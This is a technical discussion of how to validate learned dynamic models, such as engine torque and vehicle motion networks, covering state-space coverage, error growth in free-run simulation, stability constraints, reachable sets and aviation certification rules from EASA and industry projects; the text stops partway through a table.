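Suppose the torque model takes the last three values of pedal position, engine speed and torque as inputs. Dividing each of these nine variables into ten bins gives 10⁹ cells. At 100 samples per second, it would take almost four months of recording to visit them all, even if every sample landed in a new cell.

Most of these cells describe changes no engine can make, such as jumping from 1,000 to 5,000 revolutions per minute in a hundredth of a second. If a variable can move by at most one bin between samples, only 80 of its 1,000 combinations of three successive bins are possible. For three variables, this leaves 80³ = 512,000 cells, or about 0.05% of the billion. The relation between pedal, speed and torque rules out many more.

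A coverage figure needs the number of reachable cells as its denominator, but nobody can list these cells beforehand because which combinations the engine can reach depends on the dynamics the model is supposed to learn. Engineers cannot set the engine directly to each combination either, because, as Witmeur and colleagues point out, a system's state results from the starting state and all the inputs since. A rough preliminary model, like the one needed to design an excitation signal, can help list the reachable cells, but if it is wrong about the turbocharger at high boost pressure, for example, the list will be wrong there too.

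For VerticalCAS, the DLR team could exclude combinations because it knew the aircraft's maximum vertical rate. With a learned model, an empty cell can mean either that the engine cannot reach that combination or that no test has covered it. Some cells are reachable only after a fault, such as a stuck valve, when the safety monitor needs a correct torque value.

Three samples also span only a few hundredths of a second, which is too short for a turbocharger. For the two overflowing water tanks, Schoukens and Ljung describe a model with 15 past values each of the input and the output. With ten bins for each of these 30 variables, there are 10³⁰ cells. A state equation with two state variables and two inputs has only 10,000, which is a good reason to prefer a small physical state if the engineer knows which variables it must contain. (The coverage criteria for recurrent networks count the model's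 internal states, so they do not solve this problem.)

If testers count trajectories, meaning whole runs from a given starting state, any set of test drives covers only a tiny fraction of them. With ten possible pedal positions per sample, a one-second run of 100 samples has 10¹⁰⁰ possible input sequences. Neighbouring samples within a drive are also too strongly correlated to count as separate tests.

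### How errors build up

Let F be the true system, f the model and e(t) the error of the simulated output after t steps. To keep the formula short, suppose that the next output depends only on the current output and on inputs that the model and the system share. The triangle inequality splits the next error into two parts:

e(t+1) = |f(ŷ) − F(y)| ≤ |f(ŷ) − f(y)| + |f(y) − F(y)|.

The first part is the existing error after it has passed through the model. It is at most L e(t), where L is the model's Lipschitz constant with respect to its own earlier output. The second part is the one-step error at the true output. If this is at most δ, then

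e(t+1) ≤ L e(t) + δ.

If the simulation starts without an error, applying this rule t times gives

e(t) ≤ δ (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) = δ (Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply δt when L = 1. The table shows the bound for δ = 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 26 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 2 | About 3,500 |

For L = 0.9, the error bound levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, where the reduction in old errors at each step offsets the new error. For L = 1.05, the bound grows without limit.

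These are worst cases, because the bound assumes that every step adds the full 0.01 in the same direction and that the model amplifies earlier errors as strongly as it can. If L = 1 and the new errors are independent and average zero, the typical error after 100 steps is about 0.1 instead of 1. But systematic errors do not cancel. Schoukens and Ljung give the example of a system that adds a constant C at every step, which the model leaves out. The one-step prediction is always off by C, while the simulation is off by Ct after t steps, which equals the bound for L = 1.

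An error in the starting value follows the same rule. *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control with Structure-Informed Nonlinear Regressors* (2026) ran forecasts with a fully known model from noisy starting measurements. The median forecast error due to this noise was 0.0063 after one step and 0.00027 after ten, a drop of roughly 30% per step. If a model's L is above 1, a small measurement error at the start could grow instead.

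### How a good one-step result hides an unstable model

Suppose a parked car's coolant is 80 °C warmer than the surrounding air, and this difference shrinks by 0.1% every second. A faulty model predicts that it grows by 0.1% every second. The one-step error is 0.16 °C, which a tester might attribute to the sensor. After ten minutes of free-run simulation, the true difference is 44 °C and the model predicts 146 °C.

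The one-step test misses this because each new measurement corrects the model before the error can grow. Faster sampling makes the test even easier to pass, since the system changes less between samples. Schoukens and Ljung note that even a very simple linear model often predicts one step well if the sampling rate is high enough. For the water-tank model with 15 past values, a Gaussian process, they report an error of 0.057% in one-step prediction and 4.62% in simulation, about 80 times as large.

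Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity*, made a more detailed comparison for a car. Their model sends position and heading commands to a test platform that links a real vehicle with a virtual road, so it has to run without corrections. Simple physical equations give a first estimate of the car's sideways acceleration and its rate of turn, and a recurrent network corrects both. Lateral velocity v then follows from

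change in v per second = a − ur,

where a is the lateral acceleration, u the forward speed and r the rate of turn. At 100 km/h, a constant error of only 0.1° per second in r adds almost 0.5 m/s to the lateral velocity within ten seconds if nothing else corrects it.

The team recorded 46 drives, mostly lane changes, and assigned each whole drive to the training, validation or test set. They trained some models on single steps and others on one-second simulations of 100 steps. They also varied which validation error they used to choose the version to keep from each training run. For comparison, they adapted Deep Dynamics, an existing method in which a network estimates the coefficients of the vehicle equations within physical limits.

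The first column of results below comes from six test manoeuvres. The other two come from one complete 24-second drive of about 2,400 steps. All values are root mean square errors averaged over three training runs.

| Model | One-step error in lateral velocity (m/s) | Free-run error in lateral velocity (m/s) | Free-run error in lateral position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and selected on one step | 0.0117 | 0.307 | 76.9 |
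| Trained on one step, selected on 100 | 0.0123 | 0.184 | 6.1 |
| Trained and selected on 100 steps | 0.0118 | 0.026 | 2.8 |
| Deep Dynamics adaptation, selected on one step | About 0.005 | 0.030 | 35.5 |

The first three models have almost the same one-step prediction error, but their position errors range from 2.8 to 77 metres. A developer who ranked all four by one-step error would choose the Deep Dynamics adaptation. Even the model trained on 100 steps is off by most of a lane's width, although adding a penalty on position and heading errors during training reduced its error to 2.1 metres.

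The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a single drive, and the 76.9 metres has a standard deviation of about 21 metres across training runs. Ye and colleagues had no independent position measurement, so the reference position also comes from adding up recorded motion.

The length of the simulation also matters. On manoeuvres lasting four to five seconds, the position error of the model trained on 100 steps was only 0.48 metres. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a platform for AI agents that build models from measured data, warns for this reason against comparing simulation errors on trajectories of different lengths. A validation report should therefore state how long the model ran without a correction, and that time should be at least as long as the model will run uncorrected in service.

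Ye and colleagues also calculated an uncertainty band of three standard deviations around each prediction. If errors are normally distributed, such a band should contain the true value 99.7% of the time. In one-second simulations, it contained the true lateral position 91.6% of the time and the true heading only 68.5%. They suggest that a persistent error in the rate of turn could explain the low figure for heading, since such errors add up.

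One response is to train on longer simulations. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) also trains on the simulation error, because one-step criteria, though easier to optimise, "transfer poorly to free-run simulation". Another option is to predict several steps ahead directly, without feeding predictions back. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) compares these options on a simulated linear system with two states, only one of which is measured. Given enough data, the direct predictor had the lowest error, followed by a one-step model trained on the multi-step error. But a direct predictor works only for a fixed horizon, while a torque model has to keep running for as long as the car is in use.

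### Silverbox and signals beyond the training range

Silverbox, a standard benchmark for dynamic models, is an electronic circuit that behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. This is the same Duffing oscillator on which Schoukens and Ljung showed the effect of a sweep. One test signal, called the arrow because of its shape, grows to twice the maximum amplitude of the training signal. Researchers report the error over the whole arrow and over the part within the training range.

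De Carli and colleagues tested two recurrent networks that they had trained to be provably stable, a minimal gated unit (MGU) and the more common gated recurrent unit (GRU). The values are root mean square errors in millivolts:

| Model | Ordinary test signal | Whole arrow | Arrow within the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable MGU | 5.27 | 6.88 | 4.37 |
| Stable GRU | 24.67 | 24.38 | 19.37 |

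Including the large amplitudes raises the MGU's error by 57%. The error at those amplitudes alone must be higher than the figure for the whole arrow, which averages over all samples. If the large amplitudes made up a quarter of the signal, for example, their error would be about 11.5 millivolts.

Other networks behave similarly. *Nonlinear state-space identification using deep encoder networks* (2020) attributes almost all of the increase in error on the arrow to extrapolation, and *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (2026) finds that most of its network's error also comes from extrapolation. In the 2026 comparison, a model built from third-degree polynomials extrapolated better because the circuit's nonlinearity is cubic. *Non-Autoregressive vs Autoregressive Neural Networks for System Identification* (2021) gives the same explanation and notes that this advantage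 does not carry over to every system. If the spring went slack or broke at large amplitudes, the cubic formula would fail too.

Limiting the input amplitude can prevent the kind of extrapolation seen with the arrow, but it does not always limit the state, as the sweep showed near the oscillator's resonance. In the torque model, a driver who pumps the pedal at certain rhythms could cause a similar effect, even if every pedal position is well inside the tested range.

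### When a controller relies on the model

In all these tests, the inputs came from a recording or a fixed plan. A controller that uses the model to choose the inputs also influences which states the system visits. It compares possible actions and takes the one with the best predicted result. If the model overestimates how good the result of an action will be because the data contain nothing similar, the controller is especially likely to choose that action. The model's errors then lead the system to states where the model is least reliable.

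A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose the true system is

y(t+1) = 1.1 y(t) + u(t).

An existing controller always applies u = −0.3y, so every recorded step satisfies y(t+1) = 0.8 y(t). The engineer trains a model on these data and obtains

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) − u(t).

With u = −0.3y, this also gives 0.8 y(t). The model therefore fits the data perfectly, one step ahead and in free-run simulation, and it passes every test on new recordings made with the old controller. But it has the wrong sign for the effect of the input. According to the model, the best new controller is u = 0.5y, which would bring the output to zero in one step. With that controller, the true system's output grows by 60% per step.

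The data could not show the mistake because the old controller linked u to y. Adding an independent excitation signal to the controller's commands breaks this link and makes the two equations distinguishable. In a nonlinear system, the engineer also has to do this throughout the region where the new controller will operate. That region depends on the model, which has not been trained yet.

Changes in external conditions cause a related problem. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines external shifts, such as a change in electrical load, in systems such as power grids, where the available data often come from one safe operating regime. The researchers point out that models trained to predict stability labels directly from such data can perform well near the training conditions and fail when the conditions shift. A shift caused by a controller is harder to anticipate,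 because every change to the model or the controller can alter it.

Better forecasts on recorded inputs do not guarantee better control. For this reason, *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control* compares forecasts under prescribed inputs separately from its closed-loop tests. Engineers should test the model with the controller that will be used in service, and collect new data if the system reaches states that the existing data don't cover. If they then retrain the model, the controller will act differently, so they have to check again which states the system reaches.

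### Stability built into the model

One remedy is to restrict the weights so that simulation errors cannot grow without limit. De Carli and colleagues examine two forms of stability. *Input-to-state stability* means that bounded inputs lead to bounded internal states. *Incremental stability* is stricter. It means that two simulations with the same inputs converge even if they start from different states, and that small differences in the inputs cause only small differences in the states.

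For a layer of minimal gated units, a sufficient condition for the first property is

ḡ × ‖R‖ < 1.

The matrix R contains the weights through which the old state enters the new candidate, ‖R‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and ḡ is an upper limit on the gate. For example, if the gate never exceeds 0.9, the absolute weights in each row can add up to at most about 1.11. A program can check this from the weights, without running any tests. The condition for incremental stability is similar but stricter.

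In 30 training runs on data from a chemical reactor, networks trained only for accuracy never met the incremental condition. They may still have been stable, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability. Adding a penalty to the loss function and choosing suitable starting weights produced networks that met it, with slightly lower accuracy. A stricter method, which moved the weights back into an allowed region during training, lowered accuracy considerably.

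On the Silverbox arrow, the stable MGU had an error of 6.88 millivolts, compared with 2.80 for an ordinary GRU from an earlier survey. An error about 2.5 times as large could easily exceed a safety tolerance, though De Carli and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal. Their stable GRU, which also has a proof of stability, had an error of about 24 millivolts.

The internal values of a minimal gated unit always stay between −1 and 1, whatever the input, so a proof that they are bounded is quite weak evidence that the model is accurate. A torque model that always outputs 150 Nm is stable even when the true torque is different.

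Incremental stability is more useful because it can let an engineer use the error of single steps to bound the error of a long simulation. If the engineer has proved L = 0.9 and knows that the one-step error is at most δ wherever the real system goes, the simulation error never exceeds 10δ. With L = 0.99, the factor is 100, so even a one-step error of 0.5 Nm allows a simulation error of up to 50 Nm. The proof provides only L, so the engineer has to get δ from measurements or knowledge of the physics.

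De Carli and colleagues also assume in their proof that inputs lie between −1 and 1, which developers achieve by scaling. If they scale by the range of the training data, a signal at twice the training amplitude reaches 2 and falls outside the assumption. A stable model does not imply a stable system. Above a critical temperature, a battery can enter a reaction that heats it further. An incrementally stable model would misrepresent this because its built-in stability makes all simulations with the same inputs converge, including those that start above the critical temperature.

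*Neural Closed-Loop Identification* extends the idea to a model connected to a controller. The model's mathematical form guarantees a stable loop for any choice of weights, so the developer can train the model with any loss function. Like the earlier guarantee, this one applies to the loop that contains the learned model.

### Reachable sets over a time horizon

A *reachable-set computation* covers every trajectory a model can follow from the starting states and inputs an engineer specifies, whereas a simulation follows only one. At each step up to a chosen horizon, a program calculates a set that contains every possible next state, for example with interval arithmetic or linear bounds. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, no trajectory of the model can enter that region within the horizon.

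In the simple torque model x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + 0.1 u(t), x is the torque and the requested torque u can be anything from 0 to 200 Nm. If the torque starts between 100 and 110 Nm, it lies between 90 and 119 Nm after one step. It never exceeds 200 Nm, however many steps the model runs.

To make the computed range cover the real engine, the engineer has to widen the set at every step by the largest possible one-step error. With an error of up to 1 Nm, the range after one step becomes 89 to 120 Nm, and the upper limit eventually approaches 210 Nm. These limits are proven for the engine only if it stays within 1 Nm of the model's next step everywhere in the computed sets. The sets can include states that no test has visited, where the 1 Nm bound is an assumption.

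The sets can also grow because of how they are computed. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45°, as in an oscillator without friction. The true set keeps its size. But if it starts as a square and the program encloses each rotated square in a new upright one, the sides grow by a factor of √2 per step and are 32 times their original length after ten steps. Shapes that fit the set more closely reduce this growth but take more computing time. A result of "possibly unsafe" can therefore come from the method rather than the model.

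A related technique works backwards from the danger. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, which assigns a value to every state of a robot. The sign of this value separates states with a safe way to continue from states in which a collision is unavoidable "under the assumed models". For instance, a robot two metres from a wall may be moving too fast to stop in time.

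Standard programs calculate these values on a grid, which limits them to robots with few state variables. Derajić trains networks to approximate the values and replaces the grid with a search over extreme control commands, which handles up to 13 state variables. In one design, the network can only reduce the measured distance to an obstacle, so however wrong it is, it cannot classify a position inside a detected obstacle as safe. This guarantee doesn't cover the robot that is two metres from the wall and moving too fast. Whether that robot is classified as unsafe depends on how accurately the network has learned the reduction.

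In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) start without a model of the system. Their method begins with a control strategy known to be safe, collects trajectories and gradually adds strategies that it predicts to be safe with high probability. They prove that this works if the dynamics are smooth, the system can be returned to its starting conditions, and there are known limits on how irregular the safety function can be. Engineers can guess these limits high to be cautious, but this slows exploration. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies.

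Their definition of safety sets a minimum, for example 99%, for the probability of being in the safe region at each moment. If 1% of trajectories are briefly outside the region at each of ten moments, up to 10% leave it at some point, because it may be a different 1% each time. If a single excursion can destroy the system, the engineer needs a limit on the probability that a trajectory ever leaves the region.

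### Physical constraints

Engineers can also build known physics into the model. *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks* (2024) calls it a long-known truism that the most successful models combine physical insight with data. For the water tanks, a simple physical model had a simulation error of 5.93% on test data, worse than the Gaussian process at 4.62%. Adding terms for flow losses reduced the error to 1.78%. Schoukens and Ljung note that this improvement was far larger than the losses could explain, so the new terms were also compensating for other faults in the model. A coefficient named after a physical quantity may therefore not measure that quantity, even if its value is plausible.

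A stricter approach is the *port-Hamiltonian* model, which describes a system by its stored energy and by how energy enters, leaves or turns into heat. With the right restrictions on its terms, such a model cannot create energy. *Comparing model representations and fitting methods for port-Hamiltonian system identification* (2026) includes a test on two connected masses where the effect of the input was unknown. A hybrid model that used a formula for the energy and a neural network for the input's effect predicted the motion better than a model made only of formulas.

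The constraint excludes impossible behaviour but allows many wrong models. A car travelling at 30 m/s stops after 56 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s² and after 112 metres at 4 m/s². Both trajectories conserve energy, so the law does not rule out a model that predicts dry-road braking on a wet road. A constraint can also be wrong for the real system. A model built on the assumption that a fuel tank has no leak will conserve the mass of fuel even when the real tank is leaking.

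A physically plausible model can still be inaccurate over a long run. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, the Deep Dynamics adaptation had the smallest one-step error, and its coefficients had to stay within physical limits. But over the 24-second drive, its heading was off by about 8.5° and its position error was 35.5 metres, compared with 25.4 metres for the physical equations without a network.

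## Case reports and certification rules

In 2002, Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski asked that testing rule out undesirable outputs for every combination of inputs. Two later aviation projects on regression networks made narrower claims. Collins Aerospace proved certain properties of a network in small regions around its test points, and a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters proposed accepting a limited share of exceedances. EASA has set out what it expects of such networks, but much of this is guidance rather than law.

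### A bearing-life estimator at Collins Aerospace

ForMuLA was a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a system behaves. Its main example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of bearings in airborne equipment. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be the same network. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position along its input. The input includes time windows of condition indicators, values that change as the equipment wears.

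No formula gives the true remaining life of a bearing, so a program can't compare the network with a reference function over the whole domain, as it can for a fuel gauge. The team therefore checked how the output behaves when the input changes. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from Collins Aerospace, lists three properties:

- *Stability* means that small disturbances around a data point do not cause large changes in the output.
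- *Robustness* concerns inputs near the boundary of the operating domain.
- *Monotonicity* concerns trends. For example, engineers could require that the estimated life does not increase when vibration rises more steeply within the time window.

Engineers can write stability at a test point x₀ as

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ d for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ rᵢ for all i.

Here rᵢ is the largest disturbance of input i, and d is the largest acceptable change in the output. Establishing stability everywhere would require proving this for every possible x₀. Kirov and colleagues instead proved such properties only around the points of the test data set, a task existing tools could handle.

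One team combined abstract interpretation, which computes bounds on the network's output over a whole region of inputs, with simulation-based falsification, which runs the network on individual inputs from that region to look for a counterexample. If the bounds are too wide to prove the required property and the simulations find no counterexample, it remains unknown whether the property holds in that region.

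With many inputs, these regions cover very little of the domain. Suppose a window contains five indicators at 20 moments, which makes 100 numbers, and each may vary by 1% of its range in either direction. One region then fills 0.02¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁰, of the box formed by the ranges. Most of that box consists of sequences no bearing would produce, so the share of realistic sequences is certainly larger, but nobody can calculate it without knowing which sequences are realistic. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to calculate how well the local properties represent the global ones. (Clavière's method, also from Collins Aerospace, avoids this gap by covering the whole domain with regions, but he limits it to networks with few inputs.)

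A proof of stability limits the error only if engineers also know how much the true life can change within the region. Suppose the error at a test point is 40 hours, and within the region the network's output changes by at most 20 hours and the true life by at most 30. Then the error anywhere in the region is at most 90 hours. Engineers would have to derive the 30-hour limit from knowledge of how bearings wear.

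EASA concluded that the demonstrations showed how formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, can help check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks. Even a complete set of proofs would support only a modest application here, since maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground.

Proof tools can also uncover faults. Cofer reports that his team used one, Marabou, to examine a collision avoidance network from Boeing. The team found that the network always turned the aircraft away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But the network did not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance, which Cofer lists as unintended behaviour.

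### The exceedance limits proposed at Leonardo

Dalla Corte sets a statistical limit on how often a network may exceed its tolerance, and the limit is stricter when a wrong output could have more serious effects. Aviation engineers rank these effects from Minor to Catastrophic. A Major failure, for instance, significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload.

| Worst effect of a wrong output | Exceedance rate over the whole test set | Exceedance rate in each critical group |
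|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% − ε | 15% |
| Major | 5% − ε | 7.5% |
| Hazardous | 3% − ε | 4.5% |
| Catastrophic | 1% − ε | 1.5% |

The last two rows are for possible future use. According to Dalla Corte, EASA's 2024 guidance does not allow learned components whose failure could have Hazardous or Catastrophic effects. A third requirement is that the error threshold used to count exceedances must not be larger than the operational tolerance, so a developer cannot pass by choosing a generous threshold.

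The limits are surprisingly high, since a network whose errors can have Major effects may be wrong almost once in 20 outputs. Dalla Corte explains that the limits are only one part of the safety argument, which also includes monitors, fallback functions and human oversight. He calls them ambitious for the state of the art but achievable, so they seem to reflect what developers can currently demonstrate more than what the aircraft needs.

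The margin ε allows for the possibility that the true exceedance rate is higher than the rate measured in the test. Dalla Corte asks for 99.99% confidence, or δ = 0.0001, and suggests calculating the margin with Hoeffding's inequality:

2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 1%, the developer needs about 49,500 independent samples, and the measured rate may be at most 4%. With about 2,000 samples, the margin is 5%, so a network in the Major category passes only if it has no exceedances. With the zero-failure bound, 180 samples without an exceedance are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

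The requirement for critical groups exists because a good average can hide a dangerous region. Before choosing a model, the developer divides the domain into groups, for example by visibility and time of day. A group can count as critical if its exceedance rate is at or above the 80th percentile of all groups, or if it contains too little data. After choosing the model, the developer fixes the list of groups and checks the critical ones on the test set. If one fails, the developer must exclude those conditions from the operating domain or return to training.

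Dalla Corte allows higher rates in critical groups because the aircraft spends little time in those conditions. This is reasonable if the limit concerns risk per flight, but a crew flying in those conditions still faces the higher rate.

Dalla Corte also applies no margin ε to these groups, so small groups can pass easily. If 5 of 96 samples exceed the tolerance, the measured rate is 5.2%, below the 7.5% limit, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 10.6%. He worries that a margin would push developers to collect extra samples for rare conditions, so that the data no longer represent normal use. Developers could avoid this by keeping the extra samples in a separate test set.

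### The runway-alignment system

To demonstrate the method, Dalla Corte applies it to a hypothetical helicopter system that helps pilots line up with a runway. A recurrent network predicts how much the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds. Its input is ten values, such as speed, altitude and direction, sampled five times per second over the previous 12 seconds. Other software converts the prediction into a correction shown on a cockpit display. The system advises the pilots but does not control the helicopter.

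Dalla Corte specifies the operating domain with explicit limits, including:

| Variable | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Height above ground | 50 to 3,000 feet |
| Distance to the runway | 0 to 10,000 metres |
| Ground speed | 120 to 160 knots |
| Vertical speed | −2,000 to −200 feet per minute |
| Direction of travel | Within 15° of the runway's direction |

The safety analysis classifies a misleading prediction as Major, so the exceedance limits are 5% − ε overall and 7.5% in critical groups. Dalla Corte derives the tolerance from a navigation standard for approaches, which allows an error of 0.3 nautical miles. Because the network can be wrong in both latitude and longitude, he divides this by √2 and rounds down to 0.2 nautical miles. That equals 0.0033° of latitude, and he uses the same figure for longitude, which is the stricter choice.

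The tolerance taken from the navigation standard is far too loose for this task and does not describe how accurately this system must work. At 160 knots, the helicopter covers 823 metres in ten seconds. Suppose the runway runs north to south at a latitude of 45°. While the helicopter's direction of travel stays within 15° of the runway's, it can move sideways by at most 823 × sin 15°, or about 213 metres. The tolerance of 0.0033° of longitude is about 259 metres at that latitude. The error of a network that always predicts no sideways movement would therefore stay within the tolerance, even though sideways movement is what the pilot needs to correct.

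An approach covers the last 10 kilometres in two to three minutes and yields roughly 700 samples, so about 70 approaches could supply the 49,500 samples needed for a 1% margin. But neighbouring samples share almost all of their 12-second history, so they are far from independent. If the developer instead treats each approach as one observation and averages the exceedance rates across the 70 approaches, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 27%, and the network cannot pass.

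A better option would be to collect 180 independent approaches. If none contains an exceedance, the developer can claim with 99.99% confidence that fewer than 5% of approaches contain one. The approaches would also have to represent the runways, pilots and weather conditions expected in operation.

Dalla Corte gives no measured exceedance rate for the network. The example shows how an engineer would classify failures, set limits and assign requirements to each part of the system, but it does not show that a real network can meet them.

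### From exceedance rate to failures per flight hour

Aviation requirements for random hardware failures usually set a limit per flight hour. For the runway system, Dalla Corte sets this limit at 10⁻⁵ for failures with Major effects. An exceedance rate is a probability per output. Converting between the two requires knowing how many outputs the network gives per hour and how many of them must be wrong to cause harm.

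Dalla Corte sketches three cases but leaves them out of his main framework because they rest on strong assumptions. Let p be the exceedance rate and N the number of outputs per hour, which he treats as independent events. At five outputs per second, N = 18,000. For p = 5%, his formulas give:

| What counts as a failure | Probability per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One exceedance | 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ | Practically 1 |
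| Ten exceedances in a row | (N/10) p¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| At least five exceedances within ten outputs | 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ | 0.68 |

In the last row, P is the probability of at least five exceedances in a window of ten outputs, about 0.00006. The same network appears extremely safe or certain to fail, depending on what counts as a failure. If a single exceedance counted as a failure, p would have to be about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 90 million times lower than 5%, to meet the hardware limit.

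The second formula slightly underestimates the probability even if the outputs are independent, because it divides the hour into separate blocks of ten and omits runs that begin in one block and end in the next. Including these runs raises the probability to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹.

Correlation between errors has a much larger effect. Suppose the network still exceeds its tolerance 5% of the time, but each exceedance has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Exceedances then come in runs averaging ten outputs. About 90 runs begin per hour, and 39% of them last for at least ten outputs. The result is about 35 failures per hour, compared with the formula's prediction of one in more than five billion hours.

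Dalla Corte lists correlation over time as a source of uncertainty for the runway system and recommends analysing it. For this analysis, a developer needs recordings with enough exceedances to show how long they last. A very good network produces few exceedances, so its failure rate per hour may be harder to estimate than a mediocre network's.

He also questions whether the hardware limits are the right target. For conventional software, authorities generally expect developers to follow a recognised process, whose strictness depends on how serious a failure could be, and do not ask for a failure probability. A learned network has a measurable error rate, but nobody has established what rate would make it as safe as conventional software developed under that process.

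### Binding rules and guidance for aircraft

The EU's implementing rules for aviation are binding. Acceptable means of compliance describe one recognised way to satisfy them, and an applicant can propose another. EASA's concept papers come earlier and prepare developers and the authority for later rules. Dalla Corte, writing in March 2026, treats the March 2024 concept paper as the reference until implementing rules and acceptable means of compliance are available.

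| Document | Status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for air traffic services, such as ATS.OR.205 | Binding | Require a safety assessment when a provider changes its system |
| DO-178C, ARP4754B and ARP4761A | Industry standards | Describe processes for software, aircraft systems and safety assessment |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Guidance | Sets objectives for learned components and suggests ways to meet them |
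| AS6983 | Draft industry standard in May 2023 | Outlines a development process for machine learning |
| MLEAP report (May 2024) | Research | Tests methods for meeting EASA's objectives |

The research reports have the least legal weight. EASA commissioned the MLEAP report, but its disclaimer states that readers should not treat the report as a binding commitment.

In the concept paper, EASA introduces *learning assurance*, a set of development steps for systems whose behaviour comes from data. Dalla Corte describes how these steps extend the usual process, in which engineers break requirements down and later verify the finished parts in reverse order. Drawn as a diagram, that process looks like a V. Learning assurance adds a second verification in the middle, which turns the V into a W:

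1. Engineers derive requirements for the network and define its operating domain.
2. They collect separate training, validation and test data that are complete, representative and accurate.
3. They train candidate networks and select one.
4. They check its performance, stability and robustness, as well as signs of bias or overfitting.
5. They transfer the network to the operational hardware and verify it again.
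6. They check independently that the team used the data correctly throughout.

For the safety assessment, EASA asks the applicant to identify and address issues specific to machine learning. Its suggestions include choosing performance metrics that indicate reliability, detecting inputs outside the domain, assessing uncertainty, and adding a margin for generalisation. EASA leaves the choice of metrics to the applicant, and Dalla Corte proposes using the exceedance rate.

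The concept paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person who makes the decisions, and Level 2 systems, which can act automatically but let a person override them. It does not yet cover Level 3, in which the system has full authority to decide.

SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, have worked on AS6983 through a joint committee. Later drafts are numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In the 2023 outline presented by Cofer, engineers define the domain and the data, train the model, and check it for unintended behaviour. They then implement it with conventional software methods and verify that it has kept its properties on the target hardware. This process is close to EASA's, so evidence collected for one should largely be useful for the other.

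Cofer disagrees with the restriction to less serious failures and suggests two starting points for certification. If a failure has only Minor effects, he would treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements, with some additional information about its data and architecture. If the network is simple, with few sensor inputs that have clear minimum and maximum values, he would allow it even where a failure could be catastrophic, provided the developer ruled out unintended behaviour by proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data.

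His proposal makes sense for networks that replace a trusted table, because proof tools can cover the networks' entire input domain. He also suggests rounding inputs to the points in the training data, which is how Safety Nets avoid untested inputs. The argument is weaker for the car's torque estimator, which also has few inputs but has no trusted reference between its bench measurements. The quality of the reference values should therefore matter as much as the number of inputs.

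### Complete coverage without an agreed measure

The requirement for complete data is the hardest one to check. Stefani and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that EASA's guidelines require complete coverage of the operating domain, but that no standard engineering method exists to demonstrate it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* states more broadly that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use to meet EASA's objectives.

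Without an agreed measure, developers can obtain almost any coverage figure they like. Suppose an engineer measures the car's torque at only the 16 corners of its four-dimensional domain, which has ten bins per input:

| Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Range of each input | 100% |
| Convex hull | 100% |
| Pairs of bins | 4% |
| Cells | 0.16% |

All four figures are correct, and two of them would let the engineer claim complete coverage. An authority therefore needs to see the measure, the list of variables and the bin sizes as well as the percentage. Ideally, the applicant would agree on these choices with the authority before collecting the data, because an applicant who makes them afterwards can pick the combination that gives the highest percentage.

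In the executive summary of the *MLEAP* final report, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues describe experiments to find out which methods are suitable. The experiments covered three aviation tasks: transcribing radio instructions from air traffic controllers, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and replacing the tables of the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. The researchers identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, including the operating domain, the development process and other aspects of data quality.

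Ideally, a method would measure each of these factors separately, but none of the tested methods could isolate even some of them. The results helped organise an assessment, but experts still had to interpret them. For speech data, the methods gave no helpful results. Belkacem and colleagues recommend using the definition of the operating domain to decide which data to collect, then using the trained network's errors to find where the data need improvement. Developers should look for these errors in the validation data, so that the test set stays independent.

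MLEAP also examined generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between test performance and later performance. Some bounds were precise for networks of moderate size, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights gave better values to networks that generalised worse. The Hoeffding margin in Dalla Corte's thesis avoids this difficulty because it depends only on the number of independent test samples.

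For stability and robustness, Belkacem and colleagues compare three types of method:

| Question | Statistical tests | Formal proof | Field trials and expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
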